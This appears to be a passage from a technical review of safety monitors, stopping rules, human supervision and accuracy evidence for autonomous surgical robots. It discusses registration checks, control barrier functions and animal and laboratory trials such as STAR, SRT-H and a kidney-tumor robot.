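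The company behind ROBODOC patented a more elaborate monitor than the strain gauges to detect shifts in the anatomy. In *Bone motion tracking system*, Mittelstadt and Cohan attach a jointed measuring arm to the bone and read its position 10 to 100 times a second. The robot corrects its registration and keeps cutting if the bone moves by about half a millimetre or half a degree, but pauses if it moves by about 10 mm or 10°. The team therefore doesn't have to stop and register again after every small shift. The method works because a bone moves as one piece. A sensor on one edge of the liver would miss a change of shape at the other edge, and *Image-Guided Surgery* (2025) notes that even the best systems in clinical use rely largely on rigid alignment.

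Force limits detect collisions and jammed tools, but a sharp instrument can open an artery with very little force. The right limit depends on the tissue, since a force that is normal in bone could tear bowel. In keyhole surgery, a force sensor outside the body also picks up friction between the instrument and the port.

A robot can pause when its machine learning model gives a low confidence score. This fails when the model gives a wrong answer a high score, which is more likely with images unlike its training images, such as a view full of smoke or blood. Designers can add a separate test for unfamiliar images, but unusual anatomy may pass it if the image looks ordinary. Cho and colleagues found that proposals for showing surgeons when an AI recommendation is unreliable were still largely conceptual in early 2026.

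A step out of sequence is easy to detect when the order is fixed. ROBODOC's software tracked the stage of the operation and checked for procedural errors. In gallbladder removal, however, surgeons often have good reasons to change the order, so a rule enforcing a fixed sequence would stop the robot for sensible decisions. It would also miss a step done at the expected time but on the wrong structure, such as a clip placed on the main bile duct.

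Finally, changes in the patient's blood pressure, heart rate or breathing-circuit pressure can reveal bleeding, a reaction to the gas in the abdomen, or fading muscle relaxation. These measurements are slow to show some injuries. For example, a healthy adult can lose well over half a litre of blood before blood pressure falls. A cut nerve or a small hole in the bowel may not change them at all during the operation.

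### Automated registration checks

Most of these monitors depend on registration, so engineers have tried to check it automatically. Much of this work concerns software that aligns X-ray images taken during surgery with a three-dimensional scan made beforehand.

Cho and colleagues fault a 2015 check for failing in over 6% of cases. It tested alignments of the spine, partly by comparing the positions of neighboring vertebrae that had been aligned separately. But the failure rate alone doesn't show how dangerous the failures were, because a refusal causes a delay, whereas a wrong approval can injure the patient. The developers used 417 X-ray images from 31 procedures, and one version of the check gave no result for about 4% of the images but never approved a wrong alignment.

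A more recent check often made the dangerous mistake of accepting inaccurate alignments. Cho, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, trained a model on images from five cadaver pelvises to accept alignments with an error below 2 mm and reject the rest. It was right 76% of the time. Based on the published breakdown, it accepted about 41% of the alignments, and about 45% of those were too inaccurate. The test set contained many bad alignments, so the share of wrong approvals could be lower in an operating room. The model can also return both "accept" and "reject" when the evidence doesn't rule out either. A robot could treat that result as a reason to pause.

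A check on the software's position estimate can indicate high confidence even when the estimate is wrong. *When can multi-fragment 2D/3D registration be trusted?* (Xiang, 2026) examines broken pelvises, in which software has to locate several pieces of bone at once. The software searches for the positions at which a simulated X-ray best matches the real one. Sometimes it settles on a wrong position that matches better than anything nearby, and the fit there can look as precise as at the true position. With two or more X-ray views, 14% of the fragment alignments were wrong by more than 5 mm. In about a third of these, the software had calculated an error of at most 2 mm.

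To catch wrong positions, Xiang took another view and checked whether the estimated position changed. A wrong estimate usually shifts, while a correct one should not. When the software had to pass this test before declaring every fragment to be within 2 mm, the share of false declarations fell from 23% to 6%, and the number of correct declarations fell only from 362 to 345. However, Xiang chose the rule after seeing the results, which came from simulated X-rays. On real X-rays of five unbroken pelvises, none of the 2 mm declarations was false.

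The test is weaker against an error that affects every view in the same way. When Xiang shifted the outlines of the fragments by about 2 mm, 21% of the declarations were false, compared with 10% for the same 15 cases without the shift. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance, but it is expected, because a second view can't reveal an error present in both.

### A trigger that doesn't depend on the scan

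In one patient, a wrong outline made the safety check give a wrong result while a robot was drilling a cochlear implant tunnel past the facial nerve. *Prospective Validation of Facial Nerve Monitoring to Prevent Nerve Damage* points out that nobody can confirm the clearance by eye in this keyhole operation, so the guidance needs a backup. The backup is an electrical test. Near the nerve, the drill stops every 0.5 mm and the surgeon puts a probe in the tunnel to deliver a small current. If a weak current makes the face muscles respond, the nerve is close.

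*Retrospective evaluation of Facial nerve monitoring to prevent nerve damage* (Abari, Matulic and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 patients. In one patient, a scan during the operation put the nerve 0.415 mm from the drill's path, just outside the 0.4 mm limit. The nerve test suggested the nerve was closer, and the surgeon switched to conventional surgery. A later analysis found that part of the nerve's outline was wrong and the true distance was 0.290 mm. A second scan-based check using the same outline would probably have repeated the mistake.

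Another patient's scan showed only 0.222 mm, well below the minimum, yet drilling continued until the third nerve test. A limit that the team can pass like this works as a warning rather than a pause rule.

No patient in the series had facial nerve damage. Surgeons converted five of the 33 operations, including two in which a software failure had disabled the safety checks. But the nerve test is a crude measure of distance. In its best-performing mode, the current needed to produce a response explained only about a fifth of the variation in distance. The series had only two alarms, too few to estimate how often the test would miss a nerve that is too close.

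### How much room the robot needs to stop

Suppose that a robot is cutting toward an artery when something goes wrong. It keeps moving while the monitor detects the problem, while software or a person decides to stop, and while the motors brake. The artery may also be closer than the spatial model places it. The robot can therefore stop in time only if:

distance to the protected structure > position error + speed × (detection time + decision time + stopping time)

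In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026), a robot cut tumors out of artificial kidneys with a planned margin of 6 mm. If a tool were 6 mm from a tumor and moving straight toward it at 2 mm per second, a position error of up to 2 mm could leave only 4 mm, or two seconds, to stop. The table gives the distance needed to stop at different speeds, assuming that detection and braking take 0.1 seconds each and that a person needs two seconds to notice and decide.

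| Speed toward the structure | Distance needed if software stops the robot | Distance needed if a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm per second | 2.2 mm | 4.2 mm |
| 2 mm per second | 2.4 mm | 6.4 mm |
| 10 mm per second | 4.0 mm | 24.0 mm |

In this example, even a slow tool reaches the tumor before a person stops it, so the robot should stop before a person decides what to do. Jung gives a related reason for ROBODOC's speed limit: staff can stop a slow, weak robot before it does harm. The inner-ear drill avoids the problem by advancing at most 0.5 mm before the next test, however long people take to decide.

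The formula slightly overestimates the braking distance, because a tool that slows steadily travels about half as far as it would at full speed in the same time. But it underestimates the distance needed if the tissue is moving toward the tool. If breathing moves a point in the liver 5 mm to either side, with one breath every four seconds, that point reaches a speed of almost 8 mm per second. The formula must therefore use the speed at which the tool and the tissue approach each other.

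### Virtual boundaries and control barrier functions

The stopping condition can also work as a speed limit. Given the remaining distance and its total stopping time, the robot can slow down as it gets closer and avoid an abrupt halt.

The simplest of these rules is a virtual boundary, as in the Mako system for hip and knee replacement, where the arm resists if the surgeon guides the cutting tool out of the planned region. The boundary blocks movement only in the dangerous direction, so the surgeon can carry on working, whereas a pause stops all movement and requires a decision.

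Control barrier functions give engineers a precise way to build such limits. They define a quantity h that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge, for example the distance to an artery minus the position error. Software then allows only movements that satisfy:

rate of change of h + γh ≥ 0

Here γ is a positive number that the engineers choose. When the tool approaches the artery, h falls, so its rate of change is negative. The inequality limits how fast h may fall. If γ is 5 per second, the tool may approach at up to 50 mm per second when h is 10 mm, at up to 5 mm per second when h is 1 mm, and not at all when h is zero, but it may always move away. If γ equals one divided by the total stopping time, the inequality is the same as the stopping condition, so a γ of 5 per second corresponds to a stopping time of 0.2 seconds.

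Keyhole surgery usually needs more than one barrier function h. *Actuation and Control of Passive Tendon-Driven Soft Extensions Through Rigid Manipulator Motion* (2026), a study of tools that pivot through an opening, uses separate barriers for where the tool crosses the opening, how far it tilts, and how deep it goes. If no useful movement satisfies all of them, the robot should report this and wait.

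The barrier must also act on the final command. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) points out that combining a person's command with a machine's can be unsafe even if each is safe alone. If the surgeon steers left around an artery and the software steers right, the average goes straight through it. The paper's barrier reduced the time spent too close to obstacles in simulations and a virtual-reality study, but none of these tests involved surgery.

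These guarantees depend on the accuracy of the spatial model. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), which deals with heavy machinery, sets its safe boundary some distance inside the real wall. *VisionSafeEnhanced VPC* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) widens the margin as the estimated uncertainty grows. Its barrier ran on a commercial laparoscopic robot and kept the instruments in the camera's view more than 99.9% of the time, but it did not protect tissue. A similar barrier around an artery would still fail if the registration were 3 mm off and the software estimated an error of 1 mm, because it would slow the tool smoothly but still let it reach the wrong place. Virtual boundaries therefore need a pause rule that checks the registration independently.

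### Needless stops

A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 72,000 checks in a two-hour operation. If each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the robot will stop needlessly about seven times. At 100 checks a second, the fastest rate that Mittelstadt and Cohan suggest, it would stop needlessly about 72 times. To limit needless stops to one in ten operations at ten checks a second, the chance of a false alarm per check has to be about 1 in 720,000. With six such monitors running at once, the chance for each would have to be six times lower.

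Even one needless stop in ten operations may be too many. If a dangerous deviation happens once in 1,000 operations, the robot will stop needlessly 100 times for every time it stops for a real danger.

How long a stop delays surgery depends on what the team has to do next. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* examined 521 reports to the FDA, of which 146 mentioned a delay, averaging 17.9 minutes. Broken hardware was the most common problem, so a false alarm that the surgeon can clear with a button should cause a much shorter delay, though one that requires a new registration might not.

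The robot could avoid some false stops by stopping only after two alarms in a row, which would add just 0.1 seconds to the detection time, or 0.2 mm of travel at 2 mm per second. This would cut false stops from seven per operation to about one in 1,400 operations if false alarms were independent, but they rarely are. For example, blood on the camera lens spoils every picture until someone cleans it, so the second check fails for the same reason as the first. Requiring agreement between sensors that fail for different reasons works better, although a real deviation that only one of them can detect will then go unnoticed. For the most dangerous deviations, it may be wiser to let either sensor stop the robot and accept more needless stops.

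### Slow drift

Many monitors look for sudden changes because these are easy to tell apart from noise, but such monitors miss slow drift. Suppose a tracker's mount sags by 0.05 mm per minute. After an hour, the error is 3 mm. A monitor that stops the robot when the position jumps by half a millimetre between checks would never detect this drift, because in the tenth of a second between checks the mount moves less than 0.0001 mm, far below the noise of any surgical tracker.

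Comparing each reading with the position at registration partly solves the problem. In this example, the drift would exceed half a millimetre after ten minutes. Software can also keep a running total of small deviations, in which random noise largely cancels out but a steady drift builds up.

Automatic correction can also hide drift. In a system like Mittelstadt and Cohan's, the software should measure the 10 mm limit for a pause from the bone's original position. If it measured from the latest correction, a leg that slid 1 mm at a time could move several centimetres without a pause.

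If the tracker's mount sags, the reference moves and no calculation can correct the error. Someone then has to touch a fixed landmark, such as a screw in the bone, and compare its position with the model. If the reference drifts by 0.05 mm per minute, a check every ten minutes keeps the drift to about half a millimetre. This check is not possible on the liver, which has no such fixed point.

### What happens after a trigger

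Reporting a deviation and passing the decision to a person is called escalation. ROBODOC's design covers most of the steps, and a modern version could work like this:

1. The robot slows down when a reading approaches its limit. A false alarm at this stage costs little.
2. If the reading passes the limit, the robot holds still and turns off the cutting energy. ROBODOC's patent describes a direct line for this command, separate from the ordinary data link, to keep the delay short.
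3. The display shows what differs from the plan and by how much: for example, that the thigh bone has moved 1.2 mm toward the knee since registration and the limit is 0.5 mm. ROBODOC's controller froze the arm first and fetched these details afterwards.
4. The display offers options. ROBODOC's surgeons could continue, repeat the step, return to an earlier one, guide the arm out by hand, or finish the operation without the robot.
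5. The robot waits, and never resumes just because time has passed.
6. The system logs the readings before and after the stop, the limit, and who chose which option. Without a log, nobody can later tell a needless stop from a near miss.

The options offered after a stop should depend on what triggered it. After a bone slip, ROBODOC's designers considered calculating a correction from the strain gauges, but preferred to have the robot find the three marker pins in the bone again because this was simpler. A "continue" button makes sense after a brief loss of the camera picture, but after a lost registration it would let a hurried surgeon resume even though the system has detected that its model may be wrong.

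Saxena and Saxena (2025), in *Human-Supervised AI-Driven Smart Actuator System for Minimally Invasive Surgical Robotics*, propose that the robot carry out a step only while the surgeon holds down a pedal. Lifting a foot is quicker than finding a button, and the robot stops by default if the surgeon is distracted or absent. The proposal is an untested concept. Also, a surgeon who hasn't noticed the problem will keep the pedal down.

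### When holding still is dangerous

A drill in bone can usually stop where it is. In soft tissue, holding still can be dangerous too.

If an instrument has opened a vessel, the surgeon may need to press on it or clip it within seconds, with no time to work through a menu. The pause must therefore end the automated step but leave the camera running and let the surgeon take manual control at once. A clamp that is closing off a vessel must stay closed, so cutting all power is safe only if the jaws stay closed without it.

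Tissue under tension needs a different response. If the patient coughs while a robot is holding up the liver, a rigid arm may tear it, and an arm that suddenly lets go may drop it onto another instrument. It would be better for the arm to keep a gentle grip and yield once the force passes a low limit. If breathing is pushing tissue against a sharp or hot tip, the tip should back away, preferably along the path it just took, because the robot has more data on that space than on any other.

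Waiting after the robot stops can harm the patient. Surgeons often clamp the kidney's blood supply while they remove a tumor, which leaves the kidney without fresh blood until they release the clamp. Kilmer and colleagues note that a new ultrasound scan at this stage means changing instruments and prolongs the operation. The cuts also leave air gaps that ultrasound can't cross. The measurement needed to continue safely may therefore be slow or impossible. Before clamping, the team should decide how long to wait before the surgeon takes over.

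Designers therefore have to choose a safe state for each instrument and each step. ROBODOC's two levels, freezing the arm and removing its power, are a useful model. A frozen arm still has power, so the surgeon can guide it out. Removing power is the stronger response and suits cases in which the controller may have failed, but a motorized arm without power can't withdraw an instrument.

### Who lets the robot resume

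ROBODOC's controller, force monitor and safety computer could each stop the robot, but only the surgeon could restart it, by re-enabling movement on the pendant. It makes sense for stopping to be easier than resuming, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a wrong restart.

In keyhole surgery, the surgeon at the console may not have the information needed to restart the robot safely. The anesthesiologist can tell whether the muscle relaxant is working again after a cough, and the bedside assistant can see whether a robot arm is clear of the patient after it hits something. A sensible rule would let the surgeon re-enable movement only after the person who can check the cause confirms that it is gone.

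However, confirmation can't replace a measurement. If the robot stopped because its registration was in doubt, someone has to repeat the registration and check it at a point the software did not use for the alignment. A check the team can't carry out should count as failed. When Caversaccio and colleagues could not scan one patient during inner-ear drilling, partly because there was too little room for the scanner, the surgeon completed the operation conventionally.

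## Laboratory and animal tests of supervised autonomous robots

A few research robots have performed steps of soft-tissue surgery by themselves in live animals, excised organs or artificial tissue. Human supervisors stood ready to intervene and often did. A success rate therefore measures the robot and its supervisor together, and means little without knowing how many actions the supervisor approved, corrected or did by hand.

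### Stitching bowel in live pigs

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitches two cut ends of bowel together, forming a join called an anastomosis. The stitches must be evenly spaced and deep enough to keep the join from leaking. The 2016 version worked in open surgery. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* reported that it stitched excised tissue and the bowel of an anesthetized pig, and that experienced surgeons did the same tasks for comparison. A fixture held the bowel still outside the body, and the operator monitored every sub-step. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 2016 version placed 57.8% of its stitches without any adjustment.

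The team's own version operates through small incisions. The bowel hangs from threads inside the abdomen and moves with each breath. The team attaches fluorescent markers to its corners, and a near-infrared camera tracks them even through blood or thin tissue. A neural network uses the last two seconds of marker movement to classify the bowel as moving or resting between breaths. It was correct in about 92% of trials on artificial bowel and 90% of samples from pigs. The pause between breaths lasts 1.1 seconds and the needle takes half a second to pass through the tissue, so a well-timed stitch can finish before the bowel moves again, but a late one might not.

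While the bowel is at rest, the software measures its surface, proposes stitch plans and checks whether the tool would hit the tissue. The operator chooses a plan. After each stitch, the camera records the markers again, and the software compares their positions with those at the start of the plan, so it also detects slow drift. If any marker has moved more than 3 mm, the software recommends a new plan, because a shift that large would take up more than half of the opening in the tool's jaws. The operator decides whether to replan.

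STAR placed 98 of 118 stitches (83%) correctly at the first attempt on artificial bowel, which a motor moved to imitate breathing and the researchers pulled out of shape three times per run. In four live pigs, it placed 57 of 86 (66%) correctly at the first attempt, and the operator had to adjust the position for the other 29. The share that needed adjustment ranged from 17% to 46% among the pigs. The success rate was lower in the pigs even though the robot moved more slowly and the operator also fine-tuned its position before the first stitch and approved every firing of the needle.

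The adjustments in the pigs averaged 3.9 mm, more than the shift that triggers a new plan, and the largest was 8.2 mm. Saeidi and colleagues list causes such as tools that bent against the port, leaking gas, and swollen bowel that did not fit into the jaws. Comparing marker positions can't reveal a bent tool. The robot also had no sensor to tell whether both layers of bowel were in its jaws, so the operator had to watch for missed stitches. Measuring force did not solve the problem, because the sensor on the arm gives six readings, fewer than the seven or more unknown forces and torques acting on the tool.

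All four pigs survived the planned week, and their wounds healed much like that of a fifth pig, which a surgeon had stitched by hand. The surgeon repositioned the needle for 9 of 21 stitches, so STAR's adjustment rate does not look unusually high. The surgeon finished in 26 minutes, while STAR averaged 62, including about 10 for supervision and 8.5 for planning.

In the leak tests, the surgeon's join and two of STAR's four held at 1.2 psi, the highest pressure applied, but STAR's other two leaked at 0.23 and 0.12 psi. Four robot joins and one manual join are too few to support Saeidi and colleagues' conclusion that the robot could match expert surgeons on leakage. They have better evidence that STAR stitches more evenly. On artificial bowel, the spacing between stitches varied by 26% of its average with STAR, compared with 45% with manual keyhole surgery and 41% with a da Vinci robot.

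### Sharing control according to confidence

STAR's operator had to watch every stitch because a third of them needed help. In 2018 and 2021, STAR team members Saeidi and Kam worked with colleagues on confidence-based control, which is meant to reduce this burden. The robot estimates how likely its next action is to succeed, then proceeds if the estimate is high or calls on a person if it is low.

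In the pig tests, 29 of the 86 stitches needed adjustment. Suppose a confidence score had flagged 25 of those 29 and 10 of the other 57. The operator would have checked 35 stitches instead of 86, but four that needed adjustment would have gone ahead without a warning. A stricter threshold would catch some of those four but also send more good stitches to the operator.

A much simpler rule, that the robot call the operator for every corner stitch, might have covered about half of the problems without estimating anything. Corner stitches accounted for 14 of the 29 adjustments in pigs and 12 of the 20 on artificial bowel.

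Control can also be divided by instrument. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, a 2025 review, describes a simulation in which people and learned controllers worked together. The mixed teams always completed the task, and had fewer collisions when the person moved the grippers and the software moved the cutting tool. This division reverses the usual instinct to keep the cutting in human hands, and the evidence for it comes only from a simulation.

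### A learned robot that corrects itself

STAR calculates its stitches from a measured surface. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a robot to imitate people. The robot uses the arms of a da Vinci system to clip and cut the duct and artery that surgeons must close before removing a gallbladder.

SRT-H has two levels. According to the news article *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the upper model examines the five latest camera images every three seconds. It produces the next step in words, such as grabbing the gallbladder, a corrective instruction, such as moving the right arm to the right, and a flag that determines which of the two to use. The lower model turns the chosen instruction and the images from the main camera and two wrist cameras into about two seconds of movement.

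The training data came from about 17 hours of operations that people performed on 34 excised pig gallbladders. Because ordinary demonstrations mostly show what to do when things go well, the team also deliberately put the robot into bad situations, such as a missed grasp, and recorded how to recover, according to the project page for *SRT-H*.

The robot then worked on eight gallbladders it had not seen before, all outside the body, and completed all 17 steps on each one. Nobody steered the arms, but people loaded new clips and swapped tools, and the robot paused automatically for this. ZME Science's *AI powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help* reports that the robot corrected itself about six times per gallbladder. In one recorded case, the clip applier was heading for both tubes at once, and the upper model redirected it to one.

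Calling the 17 steps "a full operation" is an overstatement. They cover clipping and cutting, which are only part of a gallbladder removal, and an organ on a bench does not bleed or move with breathing.

The upper model chose the right next step 97% of the time and the right flag 95% of the time, but the right correction only 70% of the time. At one decision every three seconds, a five-minute run would include 100 decisions and about five wrong flags. The runs could still succeed because the model decides again three seconds later and most wrong movements can be reversed. However, if a mistake begins just after a decision, up to three seconds may pass before the upper model can respond, which is acceptable when the robot misses a grasp but not when it is closing a blade.

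In a separate comparison with an expert surgeon, SRT-H moved its instruments a shorter distance and more smoothly but was almost 41% slower. The team had altered the instruments so that they imitated clipping and cutting without affecting the tissue, so the surgeon and the robot could work on the same tissue. The speed figures therefore don't include the effects of real clipping or cutting, such as tissue springing apart.

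### Cutting tumors out of artificial kidneys

Kilmer and colleagues chose kidney tumor removal, a task in which a serious mistake can go unnoticed. The surgeon also removes a layer of healthy tissue around the tumor, called the margin. If the cut strays into the tumor, cancer may remain in the body, and often nobody knows until a pathologist examines the tissue hours or days later.

Their robot aims for a 6 mm margin. One arm lifts the tumor with a vacuum gripper while the other cuts underneath with a needle electrode, which passes an electric current into the tissue. Seen from below, the tumor is soon hidden by the margin tissue. The robot then estimates the tumor's position with an occupancy network, a neural network that uses the visible surface of the kidney to predict whether each point beneath it belongs to the tumor, the margin or the rest of the kidney. The team trained the networks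 separately for each patient's anatomy, using only simulated kidneys, some of them already partly cut and stretched. Before each deep cut, the camera takes a new picture, the network updates its estimate, and the software plans the next slice, 3 mm further on.

The robot has four safeguards, which the team calls interlocks:

- **Physical control:** an assistant can disconnect the arms from the computer's commands, which leaves them holding still, or unplug the cutting tool.
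- **Software halt:** the supervisor can end the movement program, and the arms begin a controlled stop within 0.008 seconds at most.
- **Speed limits:** the tools move at no more than 2 mm per second when cutting or inside tissue, 5 mm per second near tissue and 60 mm per second elsewhere.
- **Plan approval:** the screen shows every planned cut, and the cutting arm does not move until the supervisor approves it. If the supervisor rejects the plan, the robot takes a new picture and plans again.

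Kilmer and colleagues regard plan approval as the main protection against an unintended cut. The supervisor has about three seconds to react, because a tool moving at the speed limit of 2 mm per second takes that long to cross a 6 mm margin.

The robot removed eight tumors from hydrogel kidneys modelled on four patients' scans. It made 77 cuts, and none entered a tumor. The margin differed from the 6 mm target by 1.61 mm on average, but its thinnest part averaged only 2.17 mm across the eight tumors. If the tool had turned toward the tumor at such a point, the supervisor would have had about 1.1 seconds to react, instead of the three seconds a 6 mm margin would allow.

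The supervisor asked for a new plan 20 times and the robot carried out 77 cuts, so the supervisor rejected about one plan in five. Eight of the 20 requests came in a single operation, and two operations needed none. Usually, the software had failed to separate the kidney cleanly from the background, so the estimated anatomy did not match what the supervisor could see. Because the rejected plans were never carried out, nobody knows how many would have cut into a tumor. The robot achieved its 100% success rate with an attentive person checking its plans. The vacuum gripper also lost its hold three times, and someone reattached it by hand.

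To test whether the repeated pictures mattered, the team ran a version that took only one picture, at the start, and assumed that the tumor kept its shape and moved rigidly with the gripper. This version failed in all four kidneys. It cut into the tumor in three, and the supervisor halted the fourth attempt because the cutting tip had come too close to the vacuum pad. The assumption was wrong because the tissue stretched as soon as the vacuum came on, before the gripper had moved. This is strong evidence, though from only four kidneys, that a robot working on soft tissue needs new measurements during the operation.

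That halt was the only emergency stop in the 12 robot operations, so the experiment barely tested the emergency controls, although it tested plan approval repeatedly.

A kidney surgeon also removed one tumor from each patient's model and never cut into a tumor. The surgeon averaged under four minutes, compared with 12 for the robot, and removed less than half as much kidney tissue, but the surgeon's thinnest margin averaged 0.57 mm. The comparison is not quite even because the surgeon chose the margins freely, while the robot had a fixed target.

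The experiment imitated open surgery, with the kidney exposed and other organs out of the way. For keyhole surgery, the team would have to replace the large depth camera and the straight tools, and make the instruments pivot at ports. The software would also have to work despite smoke and fat, and treat neighboring organs as obstacles. The artificial kidneys did not bleed, and the robot cannot deal with bleeding.

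### Self-correction or approval in advance

SRT-H and the kidney robot reflect different views of how to handle mistakes. According to the *SRT-H* project page, no learned robot will be free of errors and longer operations give it more chances to fail, so engineers should build robots that recover from small, non-critical mistakes. A robot that succeeds at each of 17 steps 99% of the time completes all of them only 84% of the time. If it also notices and repairs nine in ten failures, that figure rises to 98%.

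Kilmer and colleagues reply that a robot can recover from an error only if someone or something detects it and the damage is reversible. A cut into a tumor is often both undetected and irreversible. They avoided end-to-end learned policies, citing SRT-H as an example, because such policies offer no guarantee about what the robot will do next. Their robot uses machine learning to estimate the anatomy but follows a fixed sequence of programmed states to decide what to do, so that a person can inspect each planned cut before the robot makes it.

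Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University co-wrote both papers and the 2022 STAR paper, so the disagreement is not between rival laboratories. It is largely about which mistakes matter in which operation. A missed grasp is easy to see, and the robot can easily try again. A clip on the wrong tube is also visible, but removing it may injure the tube. If the robot cuts the wrong duct, a corrective instruction cannot undo the cut.

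Human approval takes time, which matters if the surgeon has clamped the kidney's blood supply, although much of the kidney robot's delay came from moving the camera back and forth. Approval also depends on how accurate the information on the screen is. The single-picture version of the kidney robot cut into three tumors despite having a human supervisor. If the software draws a plan on an outdated model of the anatomy, the plan can look sensible even if it is wrong.

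The two approaches could work together. A gallbladder robot could correct its own aim as often as needed while approaching the duct, then wait for the surgeon's approval before closing a clip or a blade. The surgeon would approve eight actions, three clips and one cut on each of the two tubes, far fewer than the 100 decisions the upper model makes in five minutes. The trials of SRT-H did not include such approvals, so they don't show how much time this would add or how many bad clips it would prevent.

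### Live rabbits and accuracy at the port

Robots trained on demonstrations have also begun to operate on live animals. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes one that used two instruments and electrosurgery to remove the appendix from rabbits. It learned from recordings of a surgeon's hand-held instruments, so nobody had to operate a robot to produce the training data. It completed the operation in three of four rabbits. Operating on a live animal is a harder test than operating on an excised gallbladder, because living tissue bleeds and moves.

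*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes two gallbladder removals in live animals involving a humanoid robot, which was apparently controlled by a person at a console rather than operating autonomously. The study is still useful for its stopping rules. The team decided beforehand to switch to conventional surgery if the animal's circulation became unstable, if they could not see or reach well enough to continue safely, or if the robot's technical limits prevented safe completion. They did not have to switch in either operation.

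Robots for keyhole surgery also have to pivot the instrument accurately where it enters the body. Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source Robotics Research Platform for Autonomous Laparoscopic Surgery*, used software to make ordinary industrial arms do this. They calculated the distance between the instrument's shaft and the intended pivot point about 500 times a second. The median deviation was 0.035 mm in a phantom, 0.052 mm in excised tissue and 0.079 mm in live pigs, and all deviations stayed below 1 mm.

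These figures come from the robot's own joint readings, so they show that the arm followed its commands but not that the shaft stayed centered in the hole. If the shaft bends or the abdominal wall moves, the joint sensors may register little or nothing. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the larger deviations in pigs to the flexibility of the tissue and to pressure at the port, which shift the pivot slightly. A camera or sensor at the port would provide an independent check.

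They also trained a model to grasp a piece of bowel, pull it taut and hold it while a person worked with a second instrument. The model succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts. A separate safety program checks each command from the model before passing it to the arm, so the check doesn't depend on the model having learned safe behavior.

### Layered limits on an assistant robot

A robot can also endanger the staff around the table. *RoboAssist* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a humanoid that fetches supplies and hands them to the surgeon in a simulated operating room. The robot does not perform surgery, but its safety design is relevant to robots that do.

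The design has three layers. While walking, the robot slows down as it approaches a protected area around the surgeon and stops at the edge. During a handover it has to reach into the surgeon's space, so a model checks camera images for unexpected movements and makes the arm back away if it detects any. An independent monitor stops the robot, overriding the other two layers, if it detects abnormal force, excessive joint speed or persistent shaking. The robot then stays still until someone resets it, even if the reading has returned to normal.

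The force monitor was important because the camera-based layer took an average of 4.8 seconds to respond to a hazard, compared with 0.02 seconds for the monitor. An arm moving at 10 cm per second would travel almost half a metre before the camera-based layer responded. The two times are not strictly comparable because they were measured from different kinds of event. A force sensor also usually responds only once the robot has touched something, so a fast force limit can reduce the harm from a collision but cannot replace a camera that detects the hazard beforehand.

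Jia and colleagues also staged hazards out of the cameras' view. The robot responded protectively in all five trials with the monitor on and in two of five with it off. With so few trials, this difference could be due to chance, although one would expect it from the design.

### What eight successes in eight can show

SRT-H and the kidney robot each succeeded eight times out of eight. It is tempting to read this as a failure rate of zero, but a robot that fails fairly often can also have eight good runs in a row. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of eight successes is (1 − p)⁸. This falls to 5% when p is about 31%. At the usual 95% confidence level, eight successes therefore rule out only failure rates above 31%. In general, the upper bound after n successes and no failures is:

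1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The same kind of calculation can be used when some runs fail. *Visuomotor Grasping with World Models for Surgical Robots* (2025) reports a learned controller that picked up a needle from an excised pig stomach in 13 of 20 attempts. The table compares this result with other tests.

| Test | Runs | Failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping and cutting on excised gallbladders, Kim and colleagues | 8 | 0 | 31% |
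| Tumor removal from artificial kidneys, Kilmer and colleagues | 8 | 0 | 31% |
| Grasping and holding bowel, Rodriguez and colleagues | 20 | 3 | 34% |
| Picking up a needle, *Visuomotor Grasping with World Models for Surgical Robots* | 20 | 7 | 56% |
| Removing the appendix in live rabbits, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* | 4 | 1 | 75% |

The bowel-grasping robot failed three times and the gallbladder robot never failed, but their upper bounds are almost the same because the bowel robot had more runs. The tasks are too different to use the table to rank the robots.

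The formula assumes that trials are independent, which isn't true of steps within one operation. Steps on the same gallbladder share anatomy, lighting and camera position, so a problem that spoils one is likely to spoil others. Counting SRT-H's 136 completed steps instead of its operations would therefore give a misleadingly low upper bound of 2%, and counting the kidney robot's 77 cuts would give 4%. Kilmer and colleagues note that their own cuts aren't independent, since each one changes the shape of the tissue for the next. They add that the two operations on each patient's model aren't independent either. If the eight operations count as only four, the upper bound rises from 31% to 53%.

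The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test, so eight successes on excised gallbladders don't bound the failure rate in a patient who is bleeding.

Kilmer and colleagues cite a 5.5% rate of tumor left at the edge of the removed tissue in human operations of this type. To show with 95% confidence that a robot's rate is no higher, a team would need 53 independent operations in a row without a failure. Showing a rate below 1% would take 299. If the team changed the model or the camera partway through, the earlier operations would be evidence about a slightly different robot.

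## Accuracy measured in patients

The best measurements of robotic accuracy in patients come from the spine, because a metal screw stays where the surgeon put it and shows clearly on a scan. Surgeons place some of these screws through small cuts in the skin and others in open surgery. Measurements in the lungs and liver are fewer and rougher, because the target moves between the scan and the operation.

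### The 2 mm grading scale

With most spine robots, the surgeon inserts the screws. The robot's arm holds a guide tube over the planned entry point at the planned angle. The surgeon drills through the tube, then often puts a thin wire into the hole and drives the screw along it.

Researchers usually grade the result on the Gertzbein–Robbins scale, which depends on how far the screw sticks out of the pedicle.

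| Grade | How far the screw sticks out of the pedicle |
|---|---|
| A | Not at all |
| B | Less than 2 mm |
| C | 2 to 4 mm |
| D | 4 to 6 mm |
| E | More than 6 mm |

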